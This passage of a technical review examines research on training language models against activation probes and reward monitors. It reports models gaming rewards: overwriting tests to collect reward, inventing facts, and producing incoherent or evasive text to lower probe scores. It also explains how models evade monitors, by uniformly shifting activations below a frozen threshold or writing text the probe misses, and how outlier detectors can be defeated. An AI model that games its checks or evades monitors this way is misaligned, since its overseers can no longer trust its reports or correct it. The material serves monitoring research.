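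This resembles the earlier example in which optimization made every statement formal, so style no longer indicated whether a statement was true. Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that the probe's training data lacked correct solutions without the usual phrasing and wrong solutions with it. They suggest rewriting all solutions in the same neutral prose before fitting a probe, but did not test this.

The markers are probably only part of the explanation. The reported figures imply that in the verifier-trained model, about 17% of correct answers and 12.5% of wrong ones had three or more markers. That difference is too small to produce an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must also have relied on other information, and training must have disrupted that too. A more direct test would be to add the markers to wrong solutions, keep the rest of the text unchanged, and measure how much the probe's score rises.

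The evidence for run A's exploit is weaker still. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe run A's final model as rambling through many answers, whereas run B's gave one. But they report that their training code stopped each output after the first answer. If that applied to run A, training could not have rewarded the extra answers, and the rambling was a side effect.

### Did the probe direction become causal?

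Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction control over the model's behavior. They steered the model by adding the direction to its activation at the end of the reasoning, then compared its accuracy with what it scored when steered in a random direction. Before the probe-reward training, the difference ranged from −7 to +2 percentage points across the three strengths they tried. After run A, at the middle strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe direction and 17.0% with the random direction, a difference of +8.3 points.

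Each figure comes from only 97 puzzles. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.253 × 0.747/97 + 0.170 × 0.830/97) ≈ 0.06.

The difference was about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. At the highest strength, the difference was −0.05.

Without steering, accuracy was 23.7%, so the probe direction raised it by less than two points. Most of the reported effect comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been used as the reward, gave differences close to zero. That control is sensible, but it used about the same number of puzzles, and the claim needs a much larger test.

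### Rewards that keep a verifier

A probe can contribute to training without supplying the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three ways to limit the probe's influence and tested two.

The first design tested multiplies the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, even with a perfect probe score, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.8 earns 0.8. After 100 updates, accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when training with the verifier alone. The gain was not significant in the more conservative analysis (p ≈ 0.18), but there was no collapse.

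The limit is imperfect, because a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 gets less reward than a wrong answer with a score of 1. The model can also increase its reward by raising the probe score of its correct answers, so reassuring phrases could become more common without improving the answers.

The other tested design uses the probe to select outputs during training. The model writes eight outputs for each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores can affect the update. The verifier still supplies the reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain, and the average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this as a habit of committing early and getting it right, but with an average of 0.91, at least 9% of outputs contained no answer.

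They did not run the third design, which uses the probe only to reduce noise in training. Their usual method subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same puzzle. The proposal subtracts those answers' average probe score instead:

adjusted reward for answer i = verifier score of i − average probe score of the other answers.

The subtracted term does not depend on answer i, so it doesn't change which answers training favors on average. The same independence mattered for Choi and colleagues' refitted probe, described earlier.

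Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tested a stricter limit, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wanted to stop models from continuing to "reason" after settling on an answer. To label examples, they interrupted the model after each step and forced it to answer. They counted every step after the first correct forced answer as padding and trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to recognize these steps. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer kept its reward only if its average padding score was below a threshold, and a low score could not earn a reward by itself.

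On programming problems, the share of outputs the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. With a new probe fitted to the trained model, the share fell similarly, from 29.0% to 6.9%. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe scores, rated 73% of outputs free of padding, up from 49%. These checks suggest the behavior really changed. A simple penalty on length made outputs shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

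Parekh and Goyal also report that the original probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 throughout training. The probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out data from the original model, so the later test may have been easier. Rewarding the probe score may also have reduced accuracy. When the model gave its most probable output for each problem, its final accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training. However, each condition had only one training run, and the test set had 131 problems, so this difference could be noise.

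### Penalizing flagged answers or discarding them

Yeung and Ramaswamy changed both the probe's role and the source of the reward, so their results do not isolate the effect of selection. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made a closer comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests and collect the reward without solving the problem. To detect this kind of cheating, they applied an attention probe, fitted on data from other tasks, to the activations of the model being trained. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

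Most runs still learned to cheat when the reward included a penalty for being flagged by the probe. The probe's score affected training only through the reward, and no gradient passed through the probe. To see how the model evaded the probe, Wong and colleagues scored the same text using activations from both the original and the trained model. The model first learned to write cheating answers that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. Later its activations also changed, so the same text scored lower than before.

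Discarding flagged answers prevented this later change in the activations, but not the cheating. A penalty may cause the change because it keeps pushing the model away from flagged answers, whereas discarded answers have no influence on the model. Cheating answers that the probe misses still earn the full reward, so the model learns to produce more of them.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often but were associated with larger shifts in the activations. In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up writing only incorrect answers with low probe scores.

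A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping the true labels, and these matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. The model can learn which cheating answers a real probe misses, but it can't exploit the simulated monitors this way because their errors are random. At 90% simulated accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

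### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The main success is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire. The team trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations, meaning false claims it states as fact. Checking each claim with a web search during training would have been too expensive, so they trained probes to predict the results of those checks. They estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over 300 updates, compared with at least $344,000 for searches.

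Gemma first answered about 21,000 factual questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million claims from the answers and checked them with web searches, finding 65% supported and 23% unsupported. Gemma then responded to the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its attempts to correct or withdraw them.

Four probes were trained on these data. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. The other two supply the reward by grading corrections and retractions. The probe that marks claims is a small transformer and the rest use attention, so none is strictly a linear probe.

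During training, the model writes a long answer, and the first two probes flag suspicious claims. In a separate context, the model chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract each flagged claim and writes a short continuation. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads that text, and the relevant probe grades it from the copy's activations.

The probe's score is only part of the reward. The original Gemma also acts as a judge, using written instructions:

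- An illegible or badly formatted response earns −0.2.
- A vague response, or one that mentions the correction exercise, earns 0, as does maintaining the claim.
- A correction that passes these checks earns the probe's estimated probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.
- A retraction can earn no more than about two-thirds as much as the best correction.

A further adjustment pushes the model toward three corrections for every two retractions.

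This adjustment changed the training. At the start, the model corrected 4% of the false claims that the probes caught and retracted 13%. After 60 updates, it corrected 3% and retracted 50%, having learned retraction, the easier skill, first. By update 360, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

### What the 58% reduction includes

With the whole system running, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

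- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Much of the benefit did not require training. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model produced 31% fewer hallucinations by the same measure. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim added roughly one more percentage point.

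When the researchers did not insert corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement was not simply a result of saying less. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time, and most standard benchmark scores barely changed.

Training did have a clear side effect on true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, about one per answer. The original model stood by 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward. This is a small example of a model following a reward where the reward is wrong. The 58% figure already counts the abandoned true claims as errors.

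In this study, unlike in the arithmetic study, reward training did better than heavy selection. Without training, choosing among 256 responses by probe score raised the share of caught hallucinations that the model handled properly from 17% to 34%. Training with the reward raised it to 52%, even when the model wrote only one response.

### Did the probes still work afterward?

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on activations from both the original and the trained model, and used each set of scores to choose among 32 responses. The success rates were almost identical, at 22.7% and 22.9% for corrections and 32.7% and 32.4% for retractions. The probes that found false claims caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterward, although the reward did not depend on their scores for the new text.

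The result for the reward probes is weaker than it looks. The trained model already handled 52% of caught hallucinations properly with a single response, and selecting from 32 responses raised this only to 55%, so even a badly damaged probe might not have changed the figure much. The same selection added 14 points on the original model. The smaller gain may mean that the trained model's responses were more alike, or that the probe had become worse at ranking them.

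The reward in the study came from a fixed copy of the model, so the trained model could raise it only by producing different text, not by changing its own representations. This limits the conclusion in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web post about the study, that changing the model's behavior was far easier than changing its representations. The experiment shows that training did not disrupt the representations much as a side effect, and that the model did not find text that fooled the probes on a large scale. It doesn't show what would happen if moving the activations raised the reward.

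### Why did one reward fail and the other work?

Both studies read the probe's score from a separate copy of the model, so the use of a copy cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. Many other things differed:

| | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Reward probe | Linear, reading one token | Attention, reading the whole response |
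| Labeled data | Answers to a few hundred puzzles | About 630,000 graded responses |
| Copy of the model | Reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round | Never updated |
| Other parts of the reward | KL penalty with weight 0.001 | KL penalty with weight 0.02, and judges |
| Training | 100 updates, batch size 128 | 360 updates, batch size 32,768 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

Regularly replacing the copy with the latest model lets changes in the model's activations affect the probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy's design allowed this, while Prasad and colleagues' did not. But the exploit Yeung and Ramaswamy documented was in the text, and text could also inflate the score when the copy is fixed. Gao and colleagues' reward models never changed during optimization, and the true reward still fell. Rescoring run A's final outputs with the original model would show how much of the rise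 in its probe score came from the text.

In the arithmetic study, only a weak KL penalty discouraged polished nonsense. Prasad and colleagues used judges that rejected vague or malformed responses before the probe's score could count. These judges did not check facts, so a specific, well-written falsehood could still have passed.

The rest of the reward may matter just as much. In Prasad and colleagues' study, no part of it favored false claims. Wong and colleagues also used a probe to penalize hallucinations, in short biographies where the reward gave extra weight to detail, and the model invented facts to earn that reward. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model trained. Even their improved design reduced the problem by just 9%.

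**Data coverage** is one of the more convincing explanations. In the data for Prasad and colleagues' correction probe, 73% of the examples were attempted corrections that missed the error. Good and bad corrections often had the same form, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing form alone. The arithmetic probe had no such safeguard. Having good and bad examples that share a form may matter more than the number of examples, since the theory of Aouad and colleagues, discussed earlier, implies that more labels of the same kind help only slowly.

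Neither model size nor probe type seems sufficient to prevent evasion. Wong and colleagues used an attention probe on a model eight times larger than the arithmetic model, but the model still learned to evade it. The successful studies used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, but they also used fixed copies and more constrained rewards. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiment on their larger model.

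A model may be less likely to cheat when it has an easy, honest way to earn its reward. It can earn Goodfire's reward honestly by admitting that it isn't sure, which Gemma learned to do within 60 updates. A tiny model can raise an accurate correctness score only by solving more puzzles, which is harder than changing its phrasing. Wong and colleagues' results support this explanation, since without any monitor, all their runs learned to cheat on hard programming problems but only 60% did on an easier set.

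**The amount of optimization.** Prasad and colleagues trained on far more text than the arithmetic runs used, but their learning rate was ten times lower. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates roughly indicates how far the weights could move, and by that measure they could move nearly three times as far in the arithmetic runs. The arithmetic runs also had a weaker KL penalty. However, Prasad and colleagues' penalty did not tie the model permanently to its starting point, because they replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 updates.

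The results also depend on when training stops. If Yeung and Ramaswamy had ended run A after 20 updates, they would have seen a higher probe score and no loss of accuracy. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization might change their result. The share of hallucinations that their model corrected was still rising when training stopped.

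## What happens when training moves activations directly against a probe?

When a model is trained on gradients through a probe, the probe usually reads the model being trained, so this training lacks the safeguard that Prasad and colleagues had in reading from a fixed copy. Nanda (2026) notes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that differentiating through a probe's score gives strong signals about how to break the probe.

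*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues) is the most detailed test, comparing frozen probes with probes refitted throughout training. Models trained against frozen probes kept the unwanted behavior, while training against refitted probes greatly reduced the harmful help the models gave.

### The objective and the three regimes

In the harmfulness experiments, the model answers 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts at each step, and the probe scores every token of the answers. The training loss combines the two terms introduced earlier:

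average of max(0, 1 + s) + β · KL,

where s is a token's score and β is 4 or 16 depending on the model. When β is 16, a KL of 0.05 nats adds 0.8 to the loss, as much as a score of −0.2 on every token. Replacing the first term with cross-entropy, which never entirely stops pushing on tokens that already score as safe, gave similar results.

A KL penalty leaves activations free to change in ways that preserve the model's outputs. A commenter on the post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* gives an extreme example. Suppose someone rotates everything that the layers write to the residual stream and reverses the rotation wherever they read from it. The outputs stay the same, but a frozen probe now reads the wrong direction. Training is unlikely to produce that exact change, but a much smaller one can still make a probe inaccurate.

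In their harmfulness experiments, Libon and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused requests. The probes read layer 19 and learned from a public dataset of answers labeled safe or harmful. Training lasted at most 50 steps. StrongREJECT, an automated score from 0 to 1, measured how much the models helped with malicious requests.

For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B for 30 steps against probes at 16 layers. They had fitted the probes to honest answers and to lies the model had been told to tell. They tested the model on MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure.

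They compared three ways of handling the probe:

- **Frozen.** The probe keeps its original weights and threshold.
- **Continuously updated.** After each step, fitting resumes from the probe's latest weights, using the current model's activations.
- **Refitted from scratch.** After each step, the researchers discard the probe and fit a new one.

They also tried a detector called a polytope, which applies several linear tests and flags a token if any of them fires. In its nonlinear version, a learned encoder transforms the activation first.

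### Frozen probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40, for both models and every type of detector. For a further test on 40 other harmful requests, the researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint from each run that kept at least 95% of the original model's score on general benchmarks. These are the results for the linear probe and a nonlinear polytope with 16 tests:

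| | Mistral, linear | Mistral, polytope | Llama, linear | Llama, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The smaller differences in this table are unreliable. When the researchers scored the same checkpoints on the same requests a second time, the Llama model trained with an updated linear probe got 0.35 instead of 0.22, and the one trained with a polytope refitted from scratch got 0.38 instead of 0.22. These figures don't show which refitting method or detector is better. The advantage of refitting over freezing is much larger and appeared both times.

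The models evaded the frozen probe by lowering its average scores for harmful and harmless answers alike, until the harmful average fell below the fixed boundary. A plot of the first five steps for Llama shows the activations of both classes moving together along −w and staying separated. This is the uniform shift from the earlier example, in which recall collapsed and AUROC stayed the same.

*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post about research at Aether Research, calls a monitor "evaded" if bad behavior gets less suspicious scores than before, and "degraded" if its scores separate bad behavior from good less well than before. Training seems to have evaded the frozen probes without degrading them, since the average scores of the two classes fell together.

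The information also remained elsewhere in the activations. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models that had evaded a frozen linear probe. The new probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

### Why refitting changed the behavior

Refitting the probe makes a uniform shift in activations useless, because the next fit adjusts the probe's offset to cancel it. Each refit uses the same labeled texts, so the model's own answers score as safe only when their activations resemble those of the harmless texts. The model can achieve that directly by writing different answers, which probably explains why its behavior changed in these runs.

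On MASK, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with continuously updated linear probes, to 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope, and to 0.75 with a linear polytope. General benchmark scores changed little. In one test, a user asked for a social-media post proving that the Earth is flat. The original model listed ten "proofs," while the model trained with linear probes wrote a post debunking such claims.

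These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 MASK prompts they used to report the result. If 30 checkpoints were equally honest and their measurement errors were independent, the best would look about 0.10 better than the average by luck. Neighboring checkpoints share most of their weights and all of their prompts, so the inflation should be smaller than that. Luck might account for a fair part of the linear probe's gain of 0.16, but it's a poor explanation for the gains of 0.23 and 0.28.

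The harmfulness experiments also compared training against probes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. On Mistral, with the same examples for each method, training against updated probes balanced safety and general ability better than DPO when there were few examples. With 5,000 pairs, DPO did about as well. Probes may therefore have an advantage in this setting because they need less data.

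### Did the concept direction really rotate?

In the harmfulness runs, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. Libon and colleagues conclude that the probes were tracking a harmfulness direction that moved during training. Some of this rotation may have come from the fitting procedure instead.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten linear probes to the same layer of one unchanged model, using a different set of 500 examples for each. The average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes would have this average cosine if each pointed 60 degrees away from a direction they all shared, with the rest of its weights specific to its own examples. Two probes can therefore detect the same property while pointing in very different directions, even when the model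 hasn't changed.

Random variation was probably smaller in the harmfulness study, because its probes were trained on a much larger dataset and, under continuous updating, each fit started from the previous weights. But 90 degrees is also the typical angle between two unrelated directions, since random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always within 3 degrees of perpendicular. A useful control would be to refit probes repeatedly on the original model and measure how much their directions change. Another would be to track the difference between the class means, which should depend less on how the probe is fit.

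The sliding occurred in runs with a frozen probe, and the rotation in separate runs where the probe kept changing, so the results don't show a single process in which activations first slide and then rotate. The frozen probe's angle was zero because a frozen probe can't turn, which means the angle doesn't indicate whether the concept direction turned in those runs.

### What stayed readable

After models were trained against continuously updated detectors, new linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, within 0.03 of the scores on the original models. The harmfulness probes weren't very strong even on the original models. If probe scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to catching about half of harmful answers at a 5% false-positive rate.

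New probes did better on other datasets, detecting harmfulness with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the fine-tuning prompts, the evaluation prompts and an independent dataset. The largest loss was on Mistral after training with the polytope, where AUROC on the fine-tuning prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.91. Each figure comes from the best-performing layer. In the runs that refitted from scratch, harmfulness became harder to detect from some later layers, which could matter to a developer whose monitor depends on one of them.

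Libon and colleagues fitted and tested the new probes by running the trained model on existing labeled texts, or on answers that the original model had written. These tests show that known harmful text still produces distinctive activations, but not that a probe would detect the harmful answers that the trained model itself still writes, which are the answers most likely to have been shaped by the training.

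The researchers give one example from a trained model's own writing. When asked about a bomb, the model answered with a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb." The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. However, the recipe was harmless, so the probe could equally have been reacting to an alarming word, as harmfulness probes did in earlier tests.

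Linear probes detected lies on MASK poorly even before the honesty training. A probe fitted to instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK with the original model. New probes scored 0.72 after training with linear probes and 0.69 after training with the nonlinear polytope. Training therefore lowered the AUROC only slightly, but a developer would have had no reliable linear monitor for these lies at any point. The model's improvement on MASK also can't have depended on the probe detecting MASK lies accurately. The model may have learned to resist instructions to lie, then done the same when MASK's prompts pressured it to lie.

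*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a small project, shows why readability is worth testing on several datasets. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its deception easier for a fixed linear probe to detect. The probe got better on held-out examples of the role-played deception used in training, but worse on deception elicited in other ways. Training fewer parameters made this decline smaller but did not eliminate it. The harmfulness probes in the larger study mostly avoided this problem, although those researchers refitted their probes and trained the model for a different purpose.

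### What replaced the harmful answers

Training a model to get a low probe score doesn't show it what a good answer looks like. In the harmfulness runs with continuously updated detectors, at most 1% of responses at the chosen checkpoints were explicit refusals. Some answers redirected the request toward something harmless. Others looked like compliance but contained only placeholders or code that couldn't work.

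A large share of the responses to harmful requests, particularly on Mistral, were incoherent. One request for a plan to post fake customer reviews got an introductory line followed by the numbers 1 to 61. Such an answer counts as harmless, and it doesn't lower the general benchmark scores because it appears in response to harmful requests. Part of the improvement in the table above therefore comes from the model failing to write coherently, and a developer who wanted polite refusals would have to train for them separately. The MASK answers stayed coherent, and the honest ones typically challenged a false premise or disclosed information that the original model had concealed.

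*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same pattern, in which frozen probes are evaded and refitted ones are effective. It appears to be an earlier account of the same experiments rather than an independent replication. Its summary emphasizes answers that reinterpret a harmful request or change the subject and doesn't mention disrupted text.

Further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations undid the harmlessness gains in all four Llama models tested. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual safety training, stayed near 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training overrode a small change to the weights, but they did not test this. The probe training was also brief, with at most 800 scored answers per harmfulness run, so the models had little opportunity to learn to evade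 a probe that keeps changing. Deliberate attacks on activation monitors have succeeded in other research.

### Penalizing toxicity while the text stays fixed

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on toxic online comments. They wanted to see whether a probe could stop it from learning to write toxic replies. They used an automatic text classifier to label the model's replies and fitted linear probes to the average activation over each reply. The training loss was

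language-modeling loss + λ · p,

where p is a frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The gradient passed through the probe into the model.

The penalty had little effect. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with the penalty raised it to 35%. On 100 test prompts, that is a difference of three replies, which could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison using ten probes, the share never fell below 32% as λ increased from 1 to 1,000.

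The design of the loss may explain this. The model was trained to predict comments that people had already written, so it could lower p only by changing its activations, not by producing milder text. The language-modeling loss still rewarded it for predicting the toxic words. Models in the harmfulness study generated their own answers during training, so they could change them.

The penalty also pushes weakly on the activations that the probe is most confident are toxic. Its gradient with respect to the activation is proportional to p(1 − p)w, where p is the probe's predicted probability of toxicity and w is its weight vector. This is largest at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.98 it is only 8% of that maximum. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 + s), the gradient is the full w however high the score s is.

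Training did limited damage to the probes. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty. Newly fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.973 with the penalty and 0.958 without it. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered all the probe's scores but mostly preserved their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Such a drop would be a milder version of the shift in the frozen-probe runs on Mistral and Llama.

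### Using a probe to choose training pairs

Wehner and Fritz also used probes to label data for DPO. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The probe then picked the reply that looked least toxic as the preferred one and the reply that looked most toxic as the rejected one. For each pair, the loss was

−log σ(0.1 · (r⁺ − r⁻)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where r⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and r⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected reply. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If r⁺ rises to 10 and r⁻ falls to −10, the loss drops to 0.13.

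The starting share of toxic replies was 23%. The results after training, with AUROC for probes that had no part in it and for newly fitted ones, were:

| Source of the labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, unused probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The single probe that chose the pairs kept an AUROC of 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features the probe uses, because the model needs them to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. But a model trained on the text classifier's labels also has to make this distinction, and probes did worse on that model.

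A simpler explanation for why the probes still worked after training is that the loss puts no direct pressure on the activations to move along −w. The pairs were fixed before training began, and the loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each reply, so lowering the probe score for the same text does not itself reduce the loss.

The lower AUROC after training on the classifier's labels could have another cause. The classifier also labeled the test replies, so training on its preferences may have removed replies that were clearly toxic by its criteria and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to separate. The estimate is also imprecise. If the AUROC came from the same 100 test prompts, only 11 replies were toxic, and the standard error on 0.770 is about 0.09. Each condition had a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy.

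## Do activations look abnormal when a probe fails?

In extremal failure, optimization reaches activations unlike those used to fit the probe. A developer can catch some of these failures by measuring how unusual each activation is and no longer trusting the probe when that measure gets too high. But a probe can also fail on activations that pass the standard test for outliers, and clearly abnormal activations may not affect the probe at all.

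### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Ordinary distance from the average activation is a poor measure, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the activations' own spread as the unit. For an activation h, and a mean μ and covariance matrix Σ estimated from a reference set of ordinary activations, it is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)).

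In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations between h and the mean.

Suppose activations have two entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so the entries usually rise and fall together. The activations (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances, D², are 2.4 and 45. The second is much larger because entries this far apart are rare when the correlation is 0.9, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

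If the reference activations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The p-value is then the chance that an ordinary activation would have at least as large a D². In two dimensions it equals e^(−D²/2), which is 31% for (1.5, 1.5) and about 2 in 10 billion for (1.5, −1.5).

This test would catch one of the failures described earlier, in which a probe put a weight of 10 on a direction where the training activations had a standard deviation of 0.01. Moving an activation 1 unit in that direction moves it 100 standard deviations, which adds about 10,000 to D².

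### Reward-hacked answers as outliers

The best evidence that activations can look abnormal during failure comes from reward models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards for answers that people would not prefer. Their reward model compresses each answer into a vector and computes the reward from that vector. It is trained to predict people's preferences, as usual, but with an added penalty on the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a standard normal distribution. Encoding any information about the text increases this penalty, so the vector should mostly keep information that helps predict people's preferences.

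Miao and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, then measured D for the answers it wrote afterward. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked if they had common faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. Across four language models and 15 datasets, D was much larger for the hacked answers than for the other answers written after reinforcement learning, which stayed close to the original ones. In a comparison on one model and dataset, ordinary distance did not separate the hacked answers from the rest.

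To follow hacking during training, they calculated the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. This outlier rate should be about 1% for ordinary answers. It stayed low early in training, then rose sharply. They also used the distance as a penalty:

adjusted reward = r − γD,

where r is the original reward and γ sets the penalty's strength. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 compared answers from models trained with and without this penalty. On prompts about harmlessness, it preferred the penalized model's answer 39% of the time and the other model's 16% of the time, with ties in the remaining cases. On prompts about helpfulness, the figures were 28% and 24%.

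GPT-4 both labeled the hacking and judged the results, using criteria that covered faults easy to see in the text. A fluent falsehood might not have been an outlier. The absolute outlier rate is also hard to interpret. Miao and colleagues applied a mapping that made hacked answers easier to distinguish, and they kept only samples within a high-probability region to make the data look more normally distributed. Discarding extreme reference answers shrinks the estimated spread, which can push more than 1% of ordinary answers past the 1% cutoff.

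The result depends on the compression, which is its most important limit for probes. Without it, in a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A probe is closer to the standard reward model, because it reads activations that still carry everything else the model being probed is computing.

### What the distance penalty assumes

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty with a theory in which the true reward is a linear function of the features. The same reasoning applies to a probe. Suppose the true score is w*·h, the learned score is w·h, and the activations have mean zero. The error at h is then at most

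√((w* − w)ᵀΣ(w* − w)) · D.

The square root is the typical size of the error on ordinary activations. If it is 0.1, the error at a distance of 5 is at most 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 from the score gives a safe lower estimate.

This bound is too loose to be useful in a high-dimensional space. With 4,096 dimensions, even an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64, so the bound allows an error of 6.4. The theory also assumes that one linear rule holds everywhere and only its weights are uncertain, but in extremal failure the rule itself may stop holding.

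Mahalanobis distance can also become unreliable when an attack optimizes against it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that, in experiments on image classifiers, a small penalty on this distance cut the detection of altered images from 100% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### A shift that no single activation reveals

If activations with 4,096 dimensions follow a normal distribution, D² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. Suppose training shifts the deceptive answers by four standard deviations against the probe's direction, enough to evade a fixed threshold in the earlier example. When D² is measured from the original distribution of deceptive answers, this shift raises its average by 16, less than a fifth of D²'s standard deviation. A D² test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1.6% of the shifted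 activations.

Even that small signal can vanish if the reference set contains equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. Along the probe's direction, the deceptive answers centered on +2 before training and center on −2 afterward, where the honest answers used to be. The probe fails because the deceptive activations now resemble honest ones, and D² doesn't rise because both positions are equally far from the overall mean.

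Averaging many activations makes a shift easier to detect, because random variation mostly cancels out. If nothing has changed, n times the squared distance of an average of n activations also follows the chi-squared distribution with mean 4,096. If every activation shifts by four standard deviations in the same direction, that adds 16n. With 100 answers, the increase is 1,600, nearly 18 times the standard deviation of the chi-squared distribution, and the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the shift in advance.

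Averages help much less if only the deceptive answers move and they are rare. If 1% of answers are deceptive, a shift of 4 in those answers moves the overall average by 0.04. Detecting this would take more than 100,000 answers, or about 4,000 if the developer looks only along the probe's direction. With samples that large, an ordinary change in what users ask about could easily move the average by more than 0.04.

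A change in the average also doesn't show that the probe has failed, because the movement may be perpendicular to w.

### Measuring distance in a smaller space

The same shift stands out more in fewer dimensions. With 32 dimensions, D² has a standard deviation of 8, so an increase of 16 is two standard deviations. This may be one reason compression helped Miao and colleagues. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes another way to reduce the dimensions, by measuring Mahalanobis distance on the probe scores from all layers, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per example. However, this distance misses any change that doesn't affect the probe scores.

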